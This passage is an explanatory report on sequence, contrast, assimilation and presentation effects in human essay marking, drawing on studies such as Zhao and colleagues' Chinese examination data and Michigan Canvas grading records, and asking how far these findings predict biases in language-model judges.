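# Order, contrast and presentation effects in human essay marking, and what they predict about AI judges

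## How are essays and AI outputs scored, and what would make one a precedent for the other?

Schools, universities and examination boards depend on essay marking, and researchers have documented its faults for more than a century. *A Review of the Literature on Marking Reliability* (Meadows and Billington, 2005) goes back to 1912, when Starch and Elliott reported that teachers gave widely different marks to the same English script. Starch and Elliott expected more agreement in mathematics but found less. Later researchers studied whether scores were affected by things other than the quality of the writing, including the essay the marker had just read, the essay's position in the pile, and the handwriting.

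Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do similar work. A language model prompted to score a text or choose between texts is called an AI judge. Teachers use AI judges on student essays, and companies use them on the output of other models, for instance to decide which answers to filter out or send back for revision. Some of their faults resemble those of human essay markers. If the resemblance is more than superficial, people who run AI judges can use the older research to predict and correct errors, but otherwise that research could mislead them.

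### One essay in a pile

Suppose a class has to answer the question of whether schools should ban mobile phones, and one student hands in this:

> Schools should ban phones in lessons. A phone on the desk pulls attention away from the teacher even when nobody is using it. Some parents say they need to reach their children in an emergency, but the school office can pass on a message. A ban would also be fairer, because not every family can afford a new phone.

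The person who scores an essay is called the rater (marker or examiner in British sources). Raters usually work from a rubric, a written description of what work at each level looks like. Suppose the rubric for the phone essay has 20 points in five bands, and the middle band, 9 to 12, asks for a clear position with some support. Handwriting and layout earn no marks. The phone essay takes a position and answers one objection, but drops its last point after a sentence, so the rater places it in the middle band and then picks a score within that band, perhaps 11. This is holistic marking, in which the rater makes a single overall judgment. In analytic marking, the rater scores features such as style and grammar separately and combines the scores using fixed weights.

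Large examinations add procedures for assigning essays and combining scores. *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* (Zhao, Andersson and colleagues, 2017) describes how 88 raters spent five days scoring answers to one English writing question from a Chinese university entrance examination. A computer distributed the scanned essays at random. Two raters scored each essay independently on a 20-point scale, and the final mark was their average. If their scores differed by four or more points, a third rater also scored the essay.

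None of this determines how a rater reads. Meadows and Billington report that Milanovic, Saville and Shuhong found four approaches among examiners of English compositions. Some read every script twice, some reread only when the first reading had left them unsure, some read once, and some set a provisional mark early and read on to see whether it held. Vaughan recorded nine experienced raters talking as they graded six essays. Most of them compared the essay in hand with earlier ones, and Vaughan concluded that the essays had merged into "one long discourse" in the rater's mind. Nine raters are too few to generalise from, but many markers will probably recognise the description.

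### The same essay in front of an AI judge

To have a model score the phone essay, a developer writes a prompt, a block of text containing the instructions, the essay and usually the rubric. In pointwise judging, the model scores one text on a scale without comparing it with another. The prompt might tell the model to act as an examiner, set out the five bands, include the essay and ask for a whole number from 0 to 20. The model then returns a score, in this case 11.

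Real prompts vary a lot around this pattern. Under the pointwise prompt in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), the judge must give only a number from 0 to 100. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) used a 0–5 scale with a description for each band and a pass mark of 4, and required a reason with the score.

In pairwise judging, the model chooses the better of two texts shown together. The developer labels the phone essay A and a classmate's essay B, and asks which is better. The model returns A, B or, in some set-ups, a tie. If it returns A, the developer knows that the phone essay was judged better than the classmate's, but not whether it is any good. According to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), pairwise judging is central to collecting preferences, while rubric-based grading and feedback to students need the absolute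 judgments that pointwise scoring supplies.

A prompt can combine comparison with scoring. In a pairwise prompt from *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), the model compares two answers and then rates each from 1 to 9. The prompt also includes an instruction to ignore the order of the answers. This is a precaution against position bias, the tendency of an AI judge to favour an answer or a score option because of its place in the prompt.

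### How a score can move while the essay stays the same

Go back to the rater and suppose that 11 is the right score for the phone essay.

A contrast effect moves a score away from the level of the preceding work, so the phone essay gets 10 after five excellent essays, which make it look thin, and 12 after five poor ones. An assimilation effect moves a score towards the preceding scores, so the phone essay would get 12 after the same five excellent essays because the rater has just given them high marks. Studies of raters have found both effects.

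An order effect is a change in score that depends on how early or late the rater reads an essay, regardless of which essays came just before it. The phone essay might get 12 on the first morning and 10 on the fifth afternoon. To separate this from contrast, a researcher has to vary the neighbouring essays while keeping the essay's place in the pile fixed, or the reverse. A presentation effect is a change in score due to handwriting, print, layout or surface errors when the content stays the same.

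These effects count as errors in classical test theory, which Meadows and Billington give as X = T + E, where the observed score X is the true score T plus an error E. If the phone essay gets 10 in one pile and 12 in another, T is the same because the words are the same, so the two-point difference must come from E. The theory also assumes that errors are random and so tend to cancel over many scores, but the four effects are not random in that way. Two raters who read the same essays in the same order may both mark too low, and averaging their marks won't remove the shared error. Distributing essays at random, as in the Chinese examination, gives some protection. Examiners at the English board AQA had less of it in 2005, when their instructions were to mark one school at a time, as far as possible in order of candidate number. A middling candidate at a strong school would then have been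 marked among strong candidates.

Kapetanovic and colleagues turn the same idea into a rule for AI judges. They had judges score the same texts with three different prompts: one with the text alone, one with a note that the text was a revision, and one with that note, an attempt number and an earlier score. If judgments are independent of this added information, the mean score should be equal in all three conditions. Any reliable difference is a fault, which can be detected without knowing the true score.

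A presentation effect is an error only where the rubric gives the feature no weight. If the rubric awards marks for spelling, a lower score for misspelled work is correct. Kapetanovic and colleagues note that earlier scores can help human raters calibrate when individual ratings are noisy, but the earlier scores in their own experiment were random numbers, which contained no information about the text.

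### Effect size

A two-point shift is a bigger change on a 5-point scale than on a 20-point scale, so researchers often report an effect size, d. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around their average.

Suppose 20 raters mark the phone essay after strong essays and give it 10 on average, while another 20 mark it after weak essays and give it 11.5. In both groups the standard deviation is 3. Then

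d = (11.5 − 10) / 3 = 0.5

The neighbours have shifted the score by half a standard deviation (d = 0.5). If the scores follow a bell curve, the average mark in the higher-scoring group would be above about 69% of the marks in the other group. On a 5-point scale, a shift of 0.4 points with a standard deviation of 0.8 gives the same d.

The effect size d divides the change in scores by their spread, so a smaller change can produce a larger d. In the experiment by Kapetanovic and colleagues, the note with the earlier score lowered Claude-4.5-Sonnet's scores by 0.71 points and those of the much smaller model Llama-3.2-3B by 0.25. But d was −0.44 for Claude and −0.71 for Llama, because Llama's scores varied far less. The change in points matters to a student who has to reach a pass mark, while d is more useful for comparing studies that used different scales.

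### What a rater carries along and a model does not

Human raters can't forget the last essay on demand, so a researcher can only approximate a fresh start by waiting, which changes other things too. Meadows and Billington report that in 1930 Eells had 61 teachers mark four essays again after eleven weeks. The average correlation between a teacher's first and second marks was 0.37, where 1 would mean perfect agreement in ranking and 0 would mean none.

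A language model, by contrast, can draw only on its training and its context window, which is all the text available to it when it produces a judgment. OpenAI's *Conversation state*, a guide for programmers, describes each request to a model as "independent and stateless" unless the programmer supplies the earlier messages. So if a developer sends the phone essay in a new call without earlier messages, the model has no access to any essays it has already scored.

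An AI judge has access to a previous essay only if a person or a piece of software leaves it in the context window. This happens easily, as when a teacher pastes one essay after another into a single chat. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists a window of a million tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) for Claude Fable 5.2, or about 2,500 pages by the article's own conversion. When a long chat nears its limit, the application may replace the conversation with a summary, as Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* explains, so only a remark about an early essay might remain. Even in a new chat, ChatGPT can draw on past chats when its memory feature is on, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*; a temporary chat set to "Unpersonalized" avoids this.

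Developers sometimes deliberately keep a record of earlier grading in an AI grader's prompt. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*, based their prompt on the routine of five teaching assistants who had graded reports one after another for a graduate course. The prompt has an optional slot for the record of everything graded so far. Filling the slot puts the model in something like the assistants' position, while leaving it empty means the model grades every report as if it were the first.

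This gives researchers a control over AI judges that they never had over people. They can show a judge the phone essay after five excellent essays, delete those, and show it again after five poor ones. They can also make up the judge's earlier replies, since Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* allows programmers to insert replies that the model never wrote. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) used fresh calls to have up to 12 models score each of 2,377 essays at least three times. The repeats separate a judge's lasting severity from variation between calls. Severity differed by as much as 219 points between judges on the 1,000-point scale of a Brazilian examination. That is a large fault, but it is distinct from the four effects because a harsh judge can be harsh to every essay, regardless of its position in the pile.

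Even in a fresh call, a model has whatever biases it acquired in training, including any preference for a particular style of layout. A company can also replace the model between calls. In Sunkavalli's data, version changes shifted scores by up to 133 points. Within a single call, the type of prompt limits which effects can occur.

| Effect | Fresh pointwise call | Call that keeps earlier essays | Fresh pairwise call |
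|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | No, there is no neighbour | Possible | Possible, since the rival is a neighbour |
| Assimilation | Only if the prompt includes an earlier score | Possible | Possible if the judge rates both texts |
| Order | No | Possible as the window fills | Only as first or second place, which is position bias |
| Presentation | Possible | Possible | Possible |

### Three tests of a precedent

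Findings about human biases carry over to AI models only some of the time, so a fault in an AI judge may resemble a human bias without matching the rest of the human findings. Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, tested 45 models for eight well-known human biases and found responses that fitted the bias in 17.8% to 57.3% of instances. In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026), models had a stronger tendency than people to see victims as virtuous, but a weaker halo effect, in which one good impression, such as a prestigious job, influences other judgments.

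In this report, a finding about human markers counts as a precedent for AI judges to the extent that the same change in the input shifts AI judges' scores, the shift is in the same direction, and the same remedy helps.

The first test is met only if the change is the same for human markers and AI judges. Kapetanovic and colleagues attached an earlier score to the text being judged, which differs from putting another essay before it. The closest human counterpart is a second marker who can see the first marker's score, which independent double marking is meant to prevent.

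Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, show how to run the first two tests properly. They took five changes to survey questions that are known to shift people's answers, such as reversing the order of the options, and checked whether the same changes shifted nine models' answers in the same way. As a control, they added typos and scrambled letters, which don't shift people's answers. No model followed the human pattern on all five changes, and some models' answers moved significantly in the opposite direction. Every model's answers also shifted in response to the misspellings. Those models are long out of date, so the results are weak evidence about current ones, but the control is still worth copying. If a judge's scores shift with a stray typo as well as with the preceding essay, the judge may be unstable rather than showing a contrast effect.

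The third test concerns whether human and AI raters make similar errors for the same reasons. If similar errors respond to different remedies, they probably have different causes. Rest may help a tired person mark better, but it can't help a model. Clearing a model's context window removes the previous essay completely, and there is no way to do that with a person's memory.

A finding that passes only some of the tests can still be useful. If it passes only the first, the human research shows where to look for a fault, but copying its correction could make scores less accurate. If it passes the first two but not the third, the human research correctly predicts the fault, but a correction has to be found separately.

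## Does the essay read just before change the score of the next one?

Most studies of this question have found that the previous essay affects the next score, but they disagree about the direction. When researchers set the order of the essays, an average essay usually scores lower after good essays than after poor ones (contrast). In two large studies of real examination marking, scores moved towards the ones the rater had just given (assimilation). Correcting for the previous essay requires knowing which effect to expect, because a correction in the wrong direction adds to the error.

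### Experiments with an arranged pile

MacPherson (1960), in a master's thesis at the University of British Columbia, proposed that contrast with the preceding work might help explain why subjective evaluation is unreliable. In the experiment usually cited for this effect, Hales and Tokar (1975) had student teachers mark two essays of average quality after reading either five good essays or five poor ones. Meadows and Billington report that the marks were significantly lower after the good essays. Both groups marked the same two essays, so the natural explanation for the difference is what they had read beforehand.

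Hughes, Keeling and Tuck (1980) found that the preceding essay affected the scores of average essays more than those of good or poor ones. This makes sense for the phone essay, which is in the middle band, where a rater could defend a 9 or a 12, whereas a brilliant essay looks brilliant after almost any other. Unfortunately, many candidates are also in the middle band.

Hughes and colleagues also found that the effect tended to disappear once markers had graded a number of essays. They thought the markers had settled on a standard by then. In another experiment from the same year, they placed the block of good or poor essays late in the series and expected a smaller effect than with an early block, but the effect was no smaller. The two results are hard to reconcile, because if a settled standard reduces the effect, the effect should be smallest late in the series.

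Daly and Dickson-Markman (1982) noticed that neither set of experiments measured how raters score the essay when they have read nothing before it. Suppose the phone essay gets 10 after good essays and 12 after poor ones. Without that baseline, you can't tell whether the good essays lowered its score by a point and the poor ones raised it by a point, or whether one block caused the whole difference. Daly and Dickson-Markman added a group who rated the essay by itself, and another who rated it after a block of mixed quality. Ratings again depended on the quality of the earlier essays.

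Results from student teachers marking specially chosen essays may not carry over to real classrooms. Spear (1997) addressed this by having practising teachers mark genuine science reports, which she expected them to mark more objectively than essays. She still found contrast, and two reports of different standards were enough to produce it. Two earlier reports had more influence than one. *Marking consistency over time* (Pinot de Moira, Massey and colleagues, 2002) describes the effect as running both ways, with good work gaining from following weaker work and weaker work losing from following good work.

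Hughes and colleagues also tried analytic marking, warnings, sorting and model essays, but none of them eliminated the contrast effect. Meadows and Billington report the direction of these early results but not their size, so the best numbers on contrast come from later work outside essay marking.

Meadows and Billington also count Vaughan's recordings, in which raters compared essays aloud, as evidence of contrast. But comparing essays could instead make their scores more similar, since a rater who thinks an essay is "about as good as the last one" will probably give it a similar score.

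### What happened in real examinations

Attali (2011) studied professional raters scoring a large standardised test. According to Zhao and colleagues, Attali correlated each score with the nine scores the same rater had given just before. The correlation was positive, whereas a contrast effect would have made it negative, and it was weaker when more time passed between one rating and the next.

Correlations of this kind have two drawbacks. They take earlier scores one at a time, although a rater's impression probably comes from several together. They also treat every score as a separate piece of evidence, although two scores for the same essay obviously resemble each other, and this makes the results look more certain than they are. Zhao and colleagues built a model to deal with both problems and applied it to the Chinese examination, where 88 raters gave 146,727 scores to 67,500 essays.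 In simplified notation, the model is

score = Xβ + u(essay) + u(rater) + e

Here u(essay) is how far an essay's scores sit above or below what the model would otherwise predict, u(rater) is how generous a rater is in general, and e is whatever remains. X lists known facts about each score, and β holds the weight of each fact. Two of the facts are the student's scores on the language section of the same test and on its other writing question. The third is the share of the rater's nine previous scores that fell in the top band, from 16 to 20 points.

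Zhao and colleagues first ran the model without X. Differences between essays accounted for 51.9% of the variation in scores, and differences in raters' general severity for only 1.6%. Any influence of the previous essays has to be part of the remaining 46.5%.

They then added the three facts. The weight on the share of high scores was 1.788, with a 95% credible interval (the range that the model gives a 95% chance of containing the true value) of 1.716 to 1.863. The positive weight means that a rater who had just given many high scores tended to give the next essay a higher score.

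The figure of 1.788 points compares an essay that follows nine high scores with one that follows none. Nine in a row is very rare, at 0.2% of cases. Nearly half of all scores followed either no high score or one, and 18.6% followed four or more. So Zhao and colleagues worked out a more ordinary comparison, between four high scores among the previous nine (a share of 0.44) and one (a share of 0.11):

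1.788 × (0.44 − 0.11) = 0.59

An essay scores on average 0.59 points higher on the 20-point scale after four high scores than after one, a gain of about 13% of a standard deviation. Each extra high score adds roughly 0.2 points. The effect is small, but Zhao and colleagues point out that within the top band one or two points could decide whether a student got into university.

Raters also varied widely around the average. When Zhao and colleagues let the weight vary by rater, it ranged from 0.06 to 4.5. For seven of the 88 raters, the credible interval included zero, so the previous essay may not have influenced them at all. Contrast would have produced negative estimates, and no rater had one.

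Raters who were more lenient or had more experience of such examinations showed less assimilation. Consistency with colleagues made the biggest difference. Some raters had more essays sent to a third rater because their scores were further from the second rater's. The model predicts a gap of 2.43 in the weight between the rater with the fewest such essays and the rater with the most, which is more than the average weight.

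### Could a slow drift in severity look like assimilation?

Suppose a rater ignores earlier essays but is more generous at the start of the week. The same essay would get 12 on Monday and 10 on Friday. More of the rater's other essays would also reach the top band on Monday, so the records would show high scores following high scores. This would look just like assimilation, even though no score had influenced another.

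The model can't distinguish assimilation from day-to-day drift in a rater's severity, because u(rater) is a single number for all five days. If a rater is generous on Monday and strict on Friday, the model would attribute the change to the share of recent high scores, which does vary from day to day. Drift would also help explain why the raters who disagreed most with their colleagues seemed to assimilate most, since a rater whose severity changes will end up disagreeing with others. Meadows and Billington report such drift in a week-long study by Congdon and McQueen, in which ten of 16 examiners differed significantly in severity between the first day and the last.

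Zhao and colleagues checked whether the errors in neighbouring scores were related and concluded that they could treat them as independent, but this check could easily have missed a slow drift. They report it alongside the version of the model without X. If assimilation was real, it should also have left neighbouring errors related in that version, and the check missed it. An influence of 0.2 points per high score would produce only a weak relation between one essay's error and the next, and so would a slow drift.

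Attali's finding about time is harder to explain by drift. A standard that changes over days will barely change in an extra minute, so a slightly longer gap between two ratings shouldn't matter. But if a rater's standard shifts between sessions, after lunch for instance, the longest gaps will contain the shifts, and drift could also produce Attali's pattern.

The Chinese data would allow a better test, because at least two raters scored every essay, each working through a different random pile. The test would use rater B's score for the essay that rater A read just before the phone essay. Rater A's mood on Monday can't have affected that score, so if A's scores still rose after essays that B had scored highly, drift couldn't be the reason. Zhao and colleagues used only the rater's own earlier scores, so an unknown share of the 0.59 points may be drift.

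In the Chinese examination a computer shuffled the essays, which at least rules out another explanation for similar successive scores, that work of similar quality was grouped together. Gymnasts at the 2004 Olympics did not appear in random order. Their place in the order was related to their ability, so good performances tended to follow good ones anyway. Damisch and colleagues (2006) had to adjust for this statistically in their study of those gymnasts, which found a partial correlation of 0.31 between successive scores, a result that looks like strong assimilation.

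### Clinicians and interviewers

Medical schools have a similar problem to examination boards, since senior doctors have to score junior ones at work. In a 2012 experiment by Kevin Eva and colleagues, doctors in England and Wales graded videos of scripted performances by first-year doctors. According to UBC, where Eva works, doctors who first saw poor performances gave borderline ones grades 30 to 100 per cent better than those who first saw good performances, depending on the patient case.

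That comparison has the gap that Daly and Dickson-Markman complained about. In *Relatively speaking*, Yeates, Cardell and colleagues (2015) closed that gap by randomly assigning 61 clinicians to see the same good, borderline and poor videos in different orders. They found large contrast effects in both directions. The good performance averaged 5.01 when it followed a poor one and 4.36 when it didn't (d = 1.3). The borderline performance averaged 2.96 when it followed a good one and 3.55 when it didn't (d = 0.7).

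The clinicians' written comments also became more or less positive along with their scores. If the clinicians had only been unsure how to turn an impression into a number, the tone of their comments should not have changed. Their ratings over the whole series suggested that they compared each performance with an average of recent ones, rather than with the last one alone.

Contrast effects also appear in real assessments, where examiners use formal criteria and candidates' careers are at stake. *Are Examiners' Judgments in OSCE-Style Assessments Influenced by Contrast Effects?* (Yeates, Moreau and Eva, 2015) analyses records from a British clinical assessment and a set of Canadian medical school interviews. Candidates scored lower after high-scoring candidates. The relationship was stronger with the average of the three previous scores than with the last score, and on some occasions it explained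 up to 11% of the variation. It persisted after examiners had judged several candidates. A drifting standard would make neighbouring scores more alike, so drift can't have produced this result and may have hidden part of it.

The largest body of evidence comes from a German programme that awards study grants. Radbruch and Schiprowski (2021), in *Interview Sequences and the Formation of Subjective Assessments*, analysed 29,466 interview ratings of 14,733 candidates. Each evaluator held about twelve 35-minute interviews over two days, in close to random order, and rated candidates from 1 to 10. Two other evaluators also rated each candidate, one in a second interview and one in a group discussion. The researchers used the sum of those two ratings as an independent measure of the candidate's quality, which the Chinese study lacked.

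When the previous candidate was better by one standard deviation, the current candidate's rating fell by about 10% of a standard deviation. This effect was about three times the average effect of the other candidates in the sequence, and about 17% as large as the effect of the candidate's own quality. Evaluators who had just favoured one candidate were about 6 percentage points less likely to favour the next, compared with an average chance of 37%.

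Breaks between interviews weakened the effect, and it also weakened as evaluators saw more candidates. The second finding fits the fading Hughes and colleagues reported, although the examiners in the clinical records still showed contrast after several candidates.

These effects are much smaller than those in the video experiment, which is to be expected because an experimenter picks neighbours that are clearly good or clearly poor, while most neighbours in a real sequence differ only moderately.

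### Why do the findings conflict?

The table compares the main studies. In the fourth column, "set by researcher" means the researcher chose whether good or poor work came first, and "rater's own scores" means the researcher looked back at the scores the rater had just given.

| Study | Raters | Work scored | Measure of what came before | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hales and Tokar | Student teachers | Essays | Set by researcher | Contrast |
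| Spear | Teachers | Science reports | Set by researcher | Contrast |
| Attali | Professional raters | Real exam essays | Rater's own scores | Assimilation |
| Zhao and colleagues | Experienced raters | Real exam essays | Rater's own scores | Assimilation |
| Yeates and colleagues, videos | Clinicians | Filmed consultations | Set by researcher | Contrast |
| Yeates and colleagues, records | Examiners | Real clinical exams and interviews | Rater's own scores | Contrast |
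| Radbruch and Schiprowski | Grant alumni | Real interviews | Other evaluators' ratings, and own | Contrast |

The results in the table don't fit well with the popular explanation that training is why some raters show assimilation and others show contrast. Attali suggested that professional raters work in a partly automatic way, which makes assimilation natural, while the early experiments mostly used novices. But Spear's teachers and the clinicians were not novices, and they showed contrast.

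Novices can assimilate too. In Haar's (2004) *Assimilation and Contrast Effects in Sequential Judgments*, participants, mostly students, played the role of a teacher and graded two pupils' answers to a general knowledge test. The first pupil got either seven or one of the eight questions right, and the second always got four right. Across three experiments, the second pupil's average grade was 2.18 after the strong pupil and 2.54 after the weak one, on the German scale where 1 is the best grade. This is a weak case of assimilation, and the third experiment alone showed no effect. The Chinese data are also evidence against the idea that professional experience produces assimilation, because the most experienced raters showed less of it.

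The number of essays a rater reads may explain why contrast would fade, but not why Zhao and colleagues found an effect in the opposite direction. A rater in the Chinese examination gave about 1,670 scores on average, compared with a handful in a typical experiment. After a thousand essays, one more excellent one will hardly change a rater's idea of an average essay, so contrast could fade. Haar's participants, however, assimilated after only one earlier script.

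Zhao and colleagues explain assimilation partly by the similarity between essays. The psychologist Thomas Mussweiler has argued that people who compare two things look first for either similarities or differences, and that their judgment then follows what they found. Essays on the same topic resemble each other, so a rater would look for similarities and assimilate. Haar tested this by having participants first compare two drawings, with one group searching for similarities and the other for differences. In the first experiment, the similarities group gave the second pupil an average grade of 2.15 after the strong pupil and 2.96 after the weak one. The differences group gave 2.42 and 2.58, too close to count as an effect in either direction. Searching for differences never produced contrast. It may have weakened assimilation, but even that is doubtful, because the difference between the two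 groups was not statistically significant, either in the first experiment or when Haar pooled all three.

The interviews are a more serious problem for this explanation. Radbruch and Schiprowski found that the previous candidate had the *most* influence, in the direction of contrast, when the two candidates were alike in, for example, gender, background and field of study. They suggest that evaluators recall a similar candidate more easily and then notice any large gap in quality. Only large gaps led to contrast. If the same applies to essays, a marker reading a second essay on phones would recall the first because of the shared topic, but whether this distorted the second essay's score would depend on the gap in quality. This explains why experiments with very good and very poor neighbouring essays find so much contrast, but not why ordinary neighbours would produce assimilation.

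The two kinds of real assessment also differ in speed. The Chinese raters averaged about 330 scores a day, which is one essay every minute and a half if they worked for eight hours. A grant interview took 35 minutes. Zhao and colleagues suggest that tired raters may lack the motivation or attention to compare essays properly, and such a rater might well give a score close to the last few. This is probably the most believable explanation, and it fits Attali's finding that longer gaps went with less assimilation. But none of these researchers varied the pace of marking to see whether the effect changed direction, and Haar's participants assimilated even when they could read at their own speed.

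### The previous text and the previous score

The fourth column of the table suggests a different answer. Hales and Tokar changed the *texts* that came first, whereas Attali and Zhao et al. looked at the *scores* the rater had just given. A good text usually gets a high score, but the two could affect the next score in opposite ways. If a rater has just given an excellent text 18, the contrast with that text might lower the phone essay's score while a pull towards 18 raises it.

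Kramer and Jones, in *Sequential Effects in Facial Attractiveness Judgments Using Cross-Classified Models*, tried to separate the two with photographs of faces. In their first experiment, 36 students rated 100 faces from 0 to 9 in random order. Each face's own value was its average rating from a different group of 41 people, collected beforehand. A student's rating rose by 0.23 for each extra point they had given the previous face and fell by 0.14 for each extra point in that face's own value. The same students' ratings therefore shifted toward the score they had just given and, at the same time, away from the value of the face they had just seen.

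Kramer and Jones doubt the second number. A face's own value and the rating a student gives it are closely related (the average correlation was 0.59), and a model that contains two closely related measures can produce misleading weights for both. When they left out the previous rating and kept only the previous face's value, the contrast effect disappeared: the weight became 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero, and it was clearly positive in some of their later experiments. Ratings moved toward the previous rating in all five experiments, whether or not the model included the previous face's value.

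The push's disappearance doesn't prove that it was never there. In this experiment, students rated a face 0.87 points higher for each extra point of attractiveness. That higher rating pulls the next one up by 0.87 × 0.23 = 0.20, while the face itself pushes it down by 0.14, leaving a rise of only 0.06. Two real influences that nearly cancel would look much the same as a statistical accident, and we can't distinguish them using these data. Drift also remains a problem. Kramer and Jones removed each student's general generosity from the previous ratings, but a student who grew stricter over the hundred faces would still make the pull look stronger than it was.

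Showing people the earlier score without the work separates the two more cleanly. Haar describes one such experiment by Smither, Reilly and Buda (1988), in which participants rated a middling lecture on video. Those who had first watched and rated a good or poor lecture showed contrast, while those who had only been given a good or poor rating of the earlier performance showed assimilation. Birkel (1978) found something similar with 164 teachers who graded filmed oral examinations. The better of two pupils got a higher grade when graded second, and the weaker one got a lower grade, but teachers given information about a pupil's earlier performance gave grades closer to it.

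In both experiments, however, the earlier rating or information was about the same person. If you know that a lecturer did badly last week, it's reasonable to expect a weak lecture today. But one student's score isn't evidence about the next student's essay, so assimilation between them can't be justified in the same way.

Another experiment that Haar describes had the opposite result. Sumer and Knight (1996) had people read about a secretary's good or poor work before they rated an average performance. Those who had rated the earlier work showed contrast, while those who had only read about it showed assimilation. If the act of scoring draws the next score towards the last one, these results should have been reversed.

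The grant interviews fit the idea better. Radbruch and Schiprowski found that the previous candidate's quality still mattered after they accounted for the evaluator's vote on that candidate. The programme also told evaluators to settle their ratings only after they had seen everybody, so there was no final score yet to pull the next rating towards it. If only the push was left, you would expect contrast.

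But the clinical records don't fit this explanation as well. The researchers there used the examiners' own earlier scores, as Attali and Zhao and colleagues had done, and still found contrast, so a change of measure can't explain the whole conflict. Separating text from score shows how one rater could be subject to both effects, but not which will be stronger in a particular marking session. It also makes the 0.59 points harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues had no separate measure of how good the previous essays were, so their figure combines any pull towards the earlier scores with any contrast with the earlier texts. The true pull could be larger than the figure suggests, if contrast offset part of it, or smaller, if some of the figure came from drift.

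An experiment could settle more of this by having two groups read the same excellent essay before the phone essay, with one group giving it a low score. This is awkward with people, because raters who think an essay is excellent won't give it a 6, and if they are told to write down a 6, they won't believe it. An AI judge has no such memory of its own opinion, so a programmer can put the excellent essay in the context window with an invented score of 6, then change only the score to 18.

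## Does it matter whether an essay is marked early or late?

When an essay is marked often affects its score, though not always in the same direction. In the largest study, which covers millions of university assignments, graders gave lower scores the further they got through a pile. There was little sign of this in English public examinations, and some raters become more generous with experience. These results are easier to reconcile if "late" can mean either the end of a long sitting or the end of several weeks of marking.

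### Thirty million grades

Canvas, a website where students hand in work and teachers grade it, lists submissions by surname unless the grader changes the setting. A grader who works down the list reaches Adams first and Zimmerman last, so the same students tend to come last every time. With paper essays, a student at the bottom of one pile might be near the top of the next.

*30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias* (Pei, Wang and Li, 2023) analysed eight years of records from a large American university, which *Keeping up with the Joneses?* (UMSI News, 2024) identifies as the University of Michigan. People, rather than software, had given about 30 million of the grades. The researchers removed very small and very large classes, pass/fail tasks, attendance marks and anything graded in under five seconds on average, which left about ten million grades for all kinds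 of assignment, not just essays.

Pei and colleagues used the time stamp on each grade to work out the submission's place in its grader's queue. They rescaled the scores within each assignment so that low scores on a hard assignment wouldn't be mistaken for harsh grading. They then compared scores at later places with scores in the first ten, in queues of up to 60. Their model allowed for the grader, the class size, how early the student submitted the work, and the student's gender, ethnicity, nationality, course load and grades at school and university.

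They also sorted the queues by how closely each followed the alphabet. More than 40% were alphabetical, and about 20% were near-random, so a student's surname had little to do with their place. A smaller group ran from Z to A. The table shows the change in score, in standard deviations, compared with the first ten places.

| Place in the queue | All graders | Near-random order | Reverse alphabetical order |
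|---|---|---|---|
| 11–20 | −0.05 | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| 21–30 | −0.08 | −0.10 | −0.15 |
| 31–40 | −0.11 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| 41–50 | −0.15 | −0.18 | −0.25 |
| 51–60 | −0.21 | −0.26 | −0.33 |

If the phone essay would get 11 out of 20 when marked among the first ten, and scores have a standard deviation of 3, a fall of 0.21 standard deviations would lower its score to about 10.4.

Graders' comments also became harsher. Graders commented on about 30% of submissions, and Pei and colleagues used language models to rate the tone. In places 51–60, the comments were 0.14 standard deviations more negative and 0.08 less polite. The researchers say they controlled for the score, so lower marks alone don't explain the harsher tone.

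Students whose work was graded late also complained more, with places 51–60 drawing about three more regrading requests per thousand submissions than the first ten. Pei and colleagues take this as a sign that the grading had become less accurate, but the way they measured order weakens this evidence. They dated each grade by its last change, so if a student complains and the grader then alters the mark, that submission moves to the end of the queue. Late places will therefore seem to attract complaints even if the grading was equally good throughout. This dating method can't easily explain the lower scores, since a successful complaint normally raises a mark.

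### Why the reversed queues matter most

Low scores at the end of a queue don't prove that being marked late lowered them, because weak work may end up there when students hand it in late or graders put off submissions that look difficult. When Pei and colleagues dropped the last tenth of submissions to arrive, the fall in scores at places 51–60 shrank from 0.21 to 0.18 standard deviations. The near-random queues don't solve the problem either, because nobody shuffled them, and a grader who jumps around the list may still leave the weakest work until the end.

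Surnames are more useful here because students have them before they write. Pei and colleagues compared the scores of the same surname groups in alphabetical and near-random marking queues. In alphabetical queues, students with surnames starting with A to E scored about 0.016 standard deviations higher than in near-random ones, and those with surnames starting with U to Z scored about 0.017 lower. According to UMSI News, each difference is roughly 0.3 points on a 100-point scale, which makes a gap of 0.6 points between the two groups.

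The text of the 2023 draft gives these shifts as 0.15 to 0.16 standard deviations, ten times the figures in its results table. The table is almost certainly right, because 0.15 standard deviations would equal 0.3 points only if the standard deviation were just 2 points out of 100. KQED's *How the First Letter of Your Last Name Can Affect Your Grades* also reports the gap of 0.6 points, and describes a 2024 draft that was then under revision for *Management Science*.

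The surname gap is much smaller than the falls in the table because few queues are long. The average class had about 29 submissions. Even among students with surnames from U to Z, only 3% of submissions were in places 51–60, while a quarter were in the first ten.

Surname groups differ in other ways, though. Asian students made up 31% of the U-to-Z group and 14% of the A-to-E group, while international students made up 25% and 8% respectively. The researchers allowed for these differences but could not control for every difference between the groups.

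The reversed queues are the strongest evidence because they change students' places in the queue while differences in ability, background and graders' prejudice about names stay the same. About 5% of graders worked from Z to A, UMSI News reports, and among them the gap flipped. Students from A to E did worse than in near-random queues, and students at the end of the alphabet did better. Graders who choose to work backwards may be unusual, but if they were simply stricter, they would mark everyone lower, which would not reverse the gap.

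Graders may be too harsh by the fiftieth submission or too kind to the first few, and the flip doesn't show which. The surname gap was clearest in the humanities and social sciences, where graders probably have more room for judgment than in engineering or medicine, so essays are likely to be among the work most affected.

### Over days and weeks, the evidence is mixed

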